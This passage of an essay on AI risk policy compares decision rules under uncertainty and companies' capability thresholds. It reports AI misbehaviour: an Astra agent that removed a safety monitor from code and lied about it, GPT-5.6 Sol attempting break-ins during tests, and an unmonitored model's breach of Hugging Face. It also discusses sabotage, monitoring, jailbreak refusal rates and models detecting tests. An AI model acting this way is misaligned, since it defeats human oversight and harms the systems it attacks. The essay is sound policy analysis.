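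However, a government only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 0.4%, not its exact value. If its advisers agree only that the chance of harm is between 1% and 30%, it should restrict the AI. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It fails if the range is, say, 0.01% to 5%, because going ahead is better at the low end and worse at the high end.

Sunstein rejects as arbitrary the method of treating every outcome as equally likely when the probabilities are unknown. Under this method, the chance of harm depends on how the outcomes are divided. It is 50% if the outcomes are "harmless" and "harmful", but 67% if "harmful" is split into extinction and permanent loss of control.

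Maximin avoids this problem but can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15. Minimax regret, a rival rule that also needs no probabilities, selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. In the AI example, the largest shortfall is 40 for restricting and 10,060 for going ahead, so this rule also favours restriction. But the two rules disagree in a case imagined by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A chemical may save a dying lake or make no difference, and it will certainly do some harm to animals that drink there. Minimax regret recommends the chemical, because it could save the lake. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, because the worst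 outcome of using the chemical is that the lake dies anyway and the animals are harmed too.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only in special circumstances, which he adapted from John Rawls's work on justice. He imagines a choice between two options. With one you either receive $100 or get shot, and with the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would be foolish to take the first. Gardiner recommends maximin as a precautionary principle when four conditions hold:

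- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

AI partly meets the condition that the worst case has no known probability. Nobody can justify putting the risk at 10% rather than 20%, but few people who have studied the matter would put it at one in a trillion, so the ignorance isn't complete. Sunstein thinks that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation and that regulators can usually set some bounds on the probability.

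The condition about unacceptable outcomes is the easiest to meet, since extinction and ten million deaths both qualify. Credibility varies by threat. An AI that helps to spread an engineered disease would be using steps that biologists understand, but a threat that depends on some method nobody can imagine is harder to call realistic. The ethicist David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as precedent and coherence with what scientists already know, and he notes that a threat can be plausible even if it is extremely improbable. The break-in at Hugging Face is a precedent for an AI getting into systems without permission, but not for an AI killing billions of people.

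Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. As Sunstein says, eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths that it could have prevented, six times the minimum for a global catastrophe. A short pause on only the most capable systems would sacrifice much less, because people would keep the AI they already have. Gardiner's conditions therefore support temporary or narrow restrictions much better than a permanent ban.

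The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition differently. He thinks it holds if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. AI could then meet the condition even if it would cure most diseases. But anyone who reasons this way about extinction has to explain why running small risks of catastrophe for other benefits is acceptable, as countries do when they keep nuclear weapons.

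Sunstein also objects that the argument may be trivial where it works. If people can avoid a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing they care about, they hardly need a principle to justify doing so. The hard cases are those in which caution means giving up a lot, and Gardiner's conditions exclude most of them.

Past arguments of this kind also give reason for some modesty. Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. The example of AI might look the same in twenty years, though two false alarms about other technologies are weak evidence about this one. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's principle more directly, arguing that it doesn't match our intuitions about even the standard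 environmental cases and that a few practices from navigation work better. A captain in fog, for example, slows down and posts a lookout without first deciding whether the worst case is a rock or another ship. For AI, the equivalent might be to release systems in stages and watch what they do.

### Restriction has a worst case too

Precautionary principles vary greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law could in theory require precautionary regulation of AI, and criticizes opponents for using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to ignore the threat.

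In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) does not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, only to the strong version. The strong version calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs but keep good drugs from other patients. Tighter limits on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Some economists estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7 million it costs, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. By that estimate, which is at the pessimistic end, the arsenic rule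 could have killed nearly 30 people a year.

The same is true of AI, since a rule that delayed a dangerous system might also delay a cure for cancer. But Sunstein's criticism applies to a principle that forbids anything with a possible bad outcome, whereas maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If a restriction could lead to a loss of 100 at worst, and going ahead could lead to a loss of 10,000, maximin still favors the restriction.

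However, maximin can justify recklessness as easily as caution, depending on which worst cases people consider. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a November 2026 post by wolajacy, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence. Wolajacy expects a pause to frighten investors so badly that AI progress would slow to the pace of improvements in computer chips, and thinks the present may be the best chance humanity ever gets. If someone agrees and values the permanent loss of superintelligence at −20,000, then under maximin they should go ahead, even if a pause has only a tiny chance of becoming permanent.

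Calculating expected value at least makes people ask how likely a permanent halt is. Gulf News reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls, so short pauses don't necessarily end in a collapse. But that is weak evidence about a worldwide pause lasting years, which would cost investors far more.

Rival developers cause another problem for maximin. Suppose a government can restrict only its own companies, and a foreign company may build the dangerous AI anyway. The worst outcome is now −10,000 whatever the government does, so maximin ranks the two options equally. Restriction can still be better by expected value. If it cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, its expected value is about −41, compared with −102 for going ahead. Maximin is therefore of little use to anyone who can reduce the risk but not remove it,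 which describes every AI company and probably every government acting alone.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but finds it attractive in a few circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In his later article on uncertainty, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He warns against applying maximin to one hazard after another. If a country faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and each cost 5% of its income to eliminate, it would have nothing left to deal with a terrible but less than catastrophic hazard that had a 90% chance of happening. Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and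 he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

### Pascal's mugging

Expected value is also hard to use when the possible loss is extreme. The example above sets the loss at 10,000 units, but some people think extinction would be incomparably worse because it would also prevent the lives of all future generations. If the loss is a trillion units, the break-even probability falls from 0.4% to about 4 in 100 billion. Nobody can tell whether the risk from AI, or from almost anything else, is above or below that figure.

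Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's version of the story, a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in ten quadrillion that the mugger can and will keep the promise. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet. If he had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have promised more days to make up for it.

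The calculation is also unstable. If Pascal lowers his probability to one in ten quintillion, his expected gain falls to a tenth of a day and he should keep the wallet. But no experience could have taught him to tell that probability from his original one. He also has to consider the chance that the mugger will use magic to punish people who pay. If he thinks punishment is even slightly more likely than the reward, the answer reverses again.

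In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugger who exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. For example, somebody might tell a donor that the future could contain 10<sup>20</sup> people and that a donation would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion. In expectation, the donation would save 100,000 lives, which makes it look better than almost any ordinary charity, even though nobody could ever check whether it had any effect.

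One remedy is to ignore all probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million. But this rule would ignore each of a thousand activities that carry a risk of one in two million, even though their combined risk is about 0.05%. Another remedy is to cap how much any loss can count, but then additional deaths beyond some point would make no difference.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is right about an estimate like Hubinger's. People insure their homes against risks much smaller than 10%, and nobody thinks they are being mugged. But a sceptic may believe that the true probability is tiny. Telling this sceptic that the stakes are so high that even one chance in a trillion is enough would be a kind of mugging. People who are worried about AI need to argue that the probability is substantial,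 not just that the loss would be large.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Someone who claims that a risk is tiny has to consider how reliable that claim is. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much higher than that.

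Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates the probability of *X* assuming that *A* is true. The actual probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The chance of a flawed argument adds 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, to the almost exactly one in a million from the case where the argument is sound. The total is about 11 in a million, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

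This result depends heavily on the 1%, which is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. If the risk given a flawed argument were only 0.01%, the total would be 1.1 in a million and the report would be nearly right, but at 50% the total would be about 501 in a million. The formula shows that nobody can be confident of a very low figure without saying what would happen if the argument failed, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

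A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report is, if anything, too low an estimate. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many wrong papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. Experts also leave things out of their models. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of four to eight megatons but got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

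Another example is a safety study for an earlier American collider, which put the risk of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that something was wrong. It did contain an error. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would be around to make the argument if the Earth hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and still found that the risk was tiny.

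The same reasoning doesn't mean that nobody should ever do anything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This is also a fair answer to Pascal's mugger. An AI company can't use this argument, because there are plausible ways in which a very capable AI could do more harm than no AI.

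The formula also lowers very high estimates. Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 50% in that case, the figure falls to about 97.5%. Moderate estimates hardly change. The formula therefore matters mainly for people who are nearly certain, including any AI developer who claims that a new model couldn't possibly cause a catastrophe.

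Such a developer can reduce the chance of error with a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example above, the total risk would fall from 11 in a million to about one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve with AI, because two tests that look different may both fail if the model can detect testing.

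### Nuclear reactors and risk registers

Nuclear engineers have tried both approaches. In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators asked whether a power station could withstand the *maximum credible accident*, the worst accident they considered realistic, which was typically a break in the largest cooling pipe. If the station could contain that, they assumed it could cope with anything less severe. The method required no probabilities, but somebody had to decide which accidents were credible. The British safety engineer F. R. Farmer objected in 1967 that there was no logical way to draw that line, since a combination of ordinary faults could cause a disaster.

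The Reactor Safety Study, which the physicist and engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the American government, offered an alternative in 1975. It started with possible faults and estimated how often each safety system would then fail. If a certain leak occurs once in 1,000 years of operation, for example, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both will happen together about once in 100,000 years. The study found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than a break in the largest pipe. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. People who had concentrated on the most dramatic accident had paid too little attention to a more ordinary one. Sotala gives a similar warning about a "dumb" AI with just the skills a takeover requires.

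Probabilistic analysis gradually replaced the maximum credible accident as the way to find out which accidents matter most, although regulators still require reactors to withstand a fixed list of them. But a 1978 review found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in their figures. Multiplying probabilities also gives far too low an answer if one event can cause several failures. If each of four generators independently fails one time in 100, all four fail together one time in 100 million. But at Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators.

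This weakness would probably be worse with AI, because an AI trying to avoid one safeguard would presumably try to avoid them all, which a failing pipe does not do. Shlegeris also cites an intelligent opponent as one reason for assuming the worst. Engineers have decades of records on how often valves stick, but nobody has comparable records for an AI much more capable than today's.

For each hazard in Britain's National Risk Register, officials describe a *reasonable worst case*, the worst plausible version after they have set aside highly unlikely ones. They then estimate its likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, the reasonable worst case for a pandemic was up to 840,000 deaths, with a 5% to 25% chance over five years.

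Much depends on which scenarios the officials set aside as too unlikely to be reasonable. That choice is a judgement about probability, though it is easy to forget that anyone made it. The 2017 edition allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, and a public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

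A reasonable worst case for AI might be a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a month. That scenario would help a government decide how many backup generators to buy. It wouldn't help much in deciding whether to let a company build superintelligence, because emergency planners can't prepare for human extinction and would have little reason to include it in the risk register. The register covers dangers that a country expects to survive, so a government has to consider the others separately.

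### Waiting for better evidence

Irving wants people to pause AI development now. A government might prefer to wait until it knows the odds, but he expects the answers to come too late. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome.

The earlier example shows when he would be right. Suppose the government lets the company go ahead but will restrict the AI if a clear warning appears. Let *w* be the chance that, if the AI is harmful, the warning comes in time and the government still gets 60. With a 5% chance that the AI is harmful, waiting is better than restricting immediately only if *w* is above 92%. With a 1% chance, *w* has to be above 61%. So waiting can be sensible if the risk is small and there will probably be a warning. Irving thinks neither is true. Someone who expects a series of smaller AI disasters first, each bad enough to make governments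 act, has a much better case for waiting.

Researchers can also study existing systems while companies pause work on stronger ones. This weakens the argument that a government should learn more before it acts, but it doesn't address wolajacy's doubt that development would start again after a pause.

Irving's estimate of about 50% can be criticized as meaningless. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific". He is right if a scientific probability has to come from repeated observations or a tested model. But in the same interview, carried by Gulf News, Abbass said that the situation was still controllable and that governments should regulate AI in an agile way. This implies he believes the risk is big enough to deserve attention and small enough to manage. A percentage makes such a belief more explicit,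 but can also make it look more precise than it is.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers had warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. They had no large trials to rely on, only a few earlier flights and their own judgement, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The paper concludes that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to use rough, disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is somewhat generous to people who estimate AI risk, since Boisjoly had seen damaged seals from previous launches. But it shows that a warning can deserve attention before anyone has good statistics.

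Ben Garfinkel suggests on the Effective Altruism Forum that people may worry about AI more than about other dangers partly because it is so hard to analyse. When people first hear of a possible threat to humanity's survival, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance. For most such threats, closer study would lower that figure. Climate scientists can rule out a lot using tested models and records of past temperatures, but people who study AI have analogies and abstract arguments, so their estimates stay near where they started. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. If perfect information would have a 90% chance of lowering an estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, the right estimate beforehand is still 10%, even though it will probably turn out to have been too high.

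In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) objects to the "probability of doom" for a different reason. He thinks AI poses a serious risk to humanity's existence but finds the concept badly misleading, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He became frustrated with people at AI companies who used the phrase as if their own decisions made no difference. A single percentage also leaves out how much a policy would change the risk, which is what a government most needs to know. If two experts both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but one believes a pause would cut it to 1% and the other believes nothing would change it, only the first has a reason to support a pause.

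## Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

AI companies have to decide how to handle their next model without reliable odds of a catastrophe. Several have promised that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, they will delay releasing it, or even developing it, until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls this an *if-then commitment*. A company can make this promise without knowing how likely disaster is, but it must be able to tell whether the model has the ability.

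### From a feared harm to a threshold

A company starts with a *threat model*, an account of how AI could lead to a particular kind of harm. For example, a person with little training might use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. The company then works out what the AI would have to be able to do, such as guide a novice through the whole process, and designs a test for that ability. Finally, it decides which safeguards it will need by the time a model passes the test. In this example, the safeguards would have to stop users from getting such help and stop thieves from stealing the model's *weights*, the numerical settings needed to run a copy.

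Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). The companies said little about how they had chosen their thresholds. In December 2024, Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing them. A good threshold, or *tripwire*, is an ability that fits a plausible threat model, so that a widely available model with that ability would add to the risks society already faces. The safeguards it calls for should be difficult to put in place, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away without an elaborate plan. The ability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and its description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test.

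The remaining criterion is that the harm could be very large. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. This is a much lower threshold than ten million deaths, since Hurricane Katrina cost over $100 billion. But it excludes some obvious misuses of AI. If criminals began using AI for large-scale fraud, banks would probably respond to the early cases by improving detection before the losses became enormous.

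Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, two are about hacking, one is about persuading people much more cheaply, and one is about automating AI research. He calls the list a sketch and expects further study to change it.

The tests that companies were using in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks themselves. For example, a model might have to answer questions about biological weapons. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions certainly can't guide somebody through making a weapon. A high score shows much less, since answering questions is easier than guiding the work. Karnofsky therefore suggested designing *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still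 lack the dangerous ability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky thinks the company should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic describes its own plans and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

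Two of the thresholds are about chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon of this kind and use it. Anthropic has had safeguards against this since May 2025. They include *classifiers*, which are programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

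Anthropic's higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of that pandemic, so this is roughly where a disaster becomes a global catastrophe. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, for a team that already has millions of dollars and several people with recent PhDs. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023, so that the standard doesn't drift as people get used to better models.

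The threshold for misaligned AI depends on what a system can do and how people use it. It applies to AI that an organisation relies on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate ability to act by itself and hide what it is doing. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this will matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model used in a school could be well below the threshold. At first, a developer may be able to argue that its models aren't capable of such sabotage. Later, it would probably need to restrict and monitor them, and show that they aren't inclined to deceive people.

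The last threshold is for AI that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Research in energy, robotics or weapons would count, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's experience suggests that AI was still some way from this in the late summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed required at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed very little high-level planning to the agents.

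### What counts as doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic would also consider the automated-research threshold crossed if AI progress became twice as fast, automation was plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In its example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as before, and better methods make that computing power three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate of progress, one year would bring two years' gains, which multiply to 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the ninefold gain to 18-fold would mean progress only about 1.3 times as fast as normal.

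This standard is hard to meet if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose computing power still triples each year, because it takes time to make chips and build data centres. Methods would then have to improve 27-fold in a year, as much as they normally do in three, to bring the total gain to 81-fold. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, the total gain would be 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

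The July revision also clarified that Anthropic would not count this threshold as crossed if AI only kept progress steady. Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI would be responsible for half the progress, but the total would not be accelerating. This rule makes sense if the main fear is a runaway acceleration, but it means that AI could do a great deal of a company's research without triggering any of the safeguards attached to this threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

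METR's October estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is almost exactly the threshold in Anthropic's policy. But the estimate has a wide margin of error and covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy is about AI's capabilities as a whole, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each danger. If a model reaches *High*, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches *Critical*, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. A capable enough system could do harm before it is released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

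Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. In the 2024 wording that Karnofsky quotes, a model reaches one if it can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Both are close to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Karnofsky points out that wording like this leaves a lot of room for interpretation when somebody has to design a definitive test.

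The companies differ more over which dangers to include. OpenAI has High and Critical levels for hacking, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about it. Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion either, while Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation in 2025. Anthropic says it addresses other concerns through other policies, which may work well enough. Still, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking and nothing else could reach OpenAI's highest level while remaining below all four of Anthropic's thresholds.

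### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped it would be clear when a model had crossed a threshold. It would then add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. After two and a half years, it reported that fixed levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

Biology is Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If models keep improving at the pace METR has measured, then by the end of a nine-month trial, new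 models could complete tasks nearly six times as long as those the tested model could complete.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for automated research. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models whether or not they had crossed the threshold. Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely.

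In doubtful cases, Anthropic adds the safeguards anyway. This is sensible for a company that can afford them, since unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones. But the decision is less useful for persuading anyone else. A government considering restrictions on a whole industry will want better evidence than one company's statement that it couldn't rule out a danger.

Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to survive and copy themselves without human help, because it had come to think that level was too low to need them. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards, it decided that they did not have to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the biological threat came mainly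 from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. Both changes may have been right, and a policy that nobody could correct would be worse. But because the company makes these decisions and benefits from looser requirements, outsiders have trouble telling whether a change is justified. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year.

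### Astra reaches the Critical level

The result was clearer for OpenAI's model Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that it had, making Astra the company's first model to do so.

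Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark. OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then used Astra to look for flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, where it again found unknown ones and showed that they could be exploited.

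These expert assessments are close to what Karnofsky means by a limit eval. In cybersecurity, testers can use the real software on an isolated computer and see within hours or days whether the model succeeds. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people make a real biological weapon, so biologists have to use harmless substitutes and argue about how similar they are to the real thing. The decision about Astra still took some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples of the expert work cover one browser and one operating system.

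Reaching the Critical level slowed the project but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first measures, which were also a response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and isolated more of its research computers from the internet. It also expanded a monitoring system that examines models' internal activity and actions and is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes when it finds something worrying. The monitoring uses roughly 20 additional units of computing power for every 100 units it covers.

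The large run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI released Astra a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

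In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. For this reason, OpenAI has other safeguards, including classifiers and monitoring of suspicious accounts. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks along with a tempting opportunity to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That result doesn't rule out other kinds of misbehaviour by Astra. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

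Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in September OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor because it did worse in safety tests. This is better evidence that the company takes its tests seriously than its decision to release Astra, because rejecting a finished model is expensive.

OpenAI's framework did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. According to Exame, METR found that about 700 agents took part. A threshold for what one model can do may miss what hundreds of copies can do together, a possibility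 Karnofsky raised in his argument from numbers. OpenAI has promised to revise its framework to take more account of the environments where models operate.

### Promises to pause, and laws

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 of its policy, the company replaced that promise with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, and with recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to following alone.

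Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development. Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI and have equal chances of getting there first. A catastrophe is 1% likely if the careful company wins and 3% likely if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 2%. If the careful company drops out, the risk rises to 3%. If both stop until they have better safeguards, it might fall to 0.5%. Anthropic adds that some safeguards it had in mind for later models may be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND has concluded that it is "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

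A pause by one company might persuade a government to act or make rivals feel less hurried, but the example leaves out any effect on others. Also, if every developer thinks of itself as the careful one, they all have a reason to keep going. If a company has announced that it won't stop alone, its rivals can use that as a reason not to stop either.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving AI that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which may well be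 the most dangerous situation.

Companies have nevertheless continued to pause without waiting for rivals. Besides the two-week pause in August, OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But these pauses are voluntary, so the companies can end them at any time.

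Anthropic's policy places some checks on the company's choices. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, have to approve the risk report. If the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic also has to give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but they can't block the model.

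Some governments now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic mentions California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That minimum is a tiny fraction of the harm discussed in most arguments about AI takeover. Companies choose their own capability thresholds under the law, but the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. The possibility of a fine makes companies' commitments more reliable but also gives them a reason to commit to less.

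### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

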